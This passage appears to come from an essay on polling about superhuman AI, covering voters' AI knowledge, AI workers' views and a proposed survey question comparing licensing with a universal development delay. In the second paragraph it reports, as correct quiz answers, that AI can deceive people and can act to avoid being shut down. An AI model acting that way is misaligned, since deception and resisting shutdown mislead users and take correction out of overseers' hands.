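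Many respondents also know little about AI. Bryson Gillette asked them which of 16 tasks AI could already do. About 24 percent got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between 8 and 11, and 15 percent got 7 or fewer. Fewer than half knew that AI could already deceive people.

Among people who scored high on the test of AI knowledge, 72 percent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it was safe, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. Low scorers were the only group to put technology companies first when asked who should decide. This suggests that learning more about AI would increase support for strict rules, but the test also partly measured worry. Some of the correct answers were themselves alarming, including that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and people already worried about AI were more likely to get those right.

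Experience with AI had the opposite association. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, as did 46 percent of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert. They may understand the technology better than other people, or they may like it because they earn their living from it. Neither group's answers show what the average voter would want after hearing both sides.

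Opinions may also be weakly held. AI ranked last in importance to voters among 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group. People who have thought little about a subject can change their minds when a politician they trust takes a position or when something goes badly wrong. A single catastrophe could raise support for a delay far above anything in these surveys, and a cure for a common cancer might lower it.

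### A question that compares licences with delay

A fair question has to tell people that a licence allows some organisations to do what others may not, and that an equal delay also binds governments. It should use the same judge for both rules, because otherwise people may simply choose the judge they trust more. It also needs other options, so that people who want neither rule can say so. One version would be:

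> Some organisations want to build AI systems much more capable than today's. Which of these rules would you prefer?
>
> A. Organisations that an independent safety agency approves may build these systems. It is illegal for anyone else to build them.
>
> B. Nobody may build these systems, including companies, governments and armed forces, until the independent safety agency finds that there is a safe way to do it. After that, anyone who uses the safe method may build them.
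>
> C. Anyone may build these systems if they follow government safety rules. They do not need approval first.
>
> D. Anyone may build these systems, and there are no special rules.
>
> E. Not sure.

Everyone who didn't choose A or B would then get a second question: "If you had to choose between A and B, which would you prefer?" The first question would show how many people want each rule, and the second would allow a direct comparison. Pollsters should randomise the order of the options, since people tend to favour whichever they see first on a screen.

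A random half of the respondents should also see the main objection to each rule. For A, the objection could be that a few organisations might gain great power and make mistakes that harm everyone. For B, it could be that people would wait longer for new medicines and that some developers might cheat. In a separate random split, pollsters could tell half the respondents that China has agreed to the same rule and the other half that it has not. With 4,000 respondents, each comparison would be between two groups of 2,000, and the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more after weighting. If support for B were much lower among those told that China had not agreed, it would be misleading to count people who support B only if China joins as supporters of an American pause.

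Pollsters should then ask people who chose licensing who ought to be able to get approval: private companies, universities, the armed forces, an international laboratory, or any of them. The answers would finally show who these people think should build powerful AI. Pollsters could also ask them whether they would still choose licensing if the agency approved only three companies. Those who would not probably object to giving a few companies a special right. They could also ask people who chose the delay whether they would still choose it if it lasted ten years. People who then reject it may want only enough time for inspectors to catch up.
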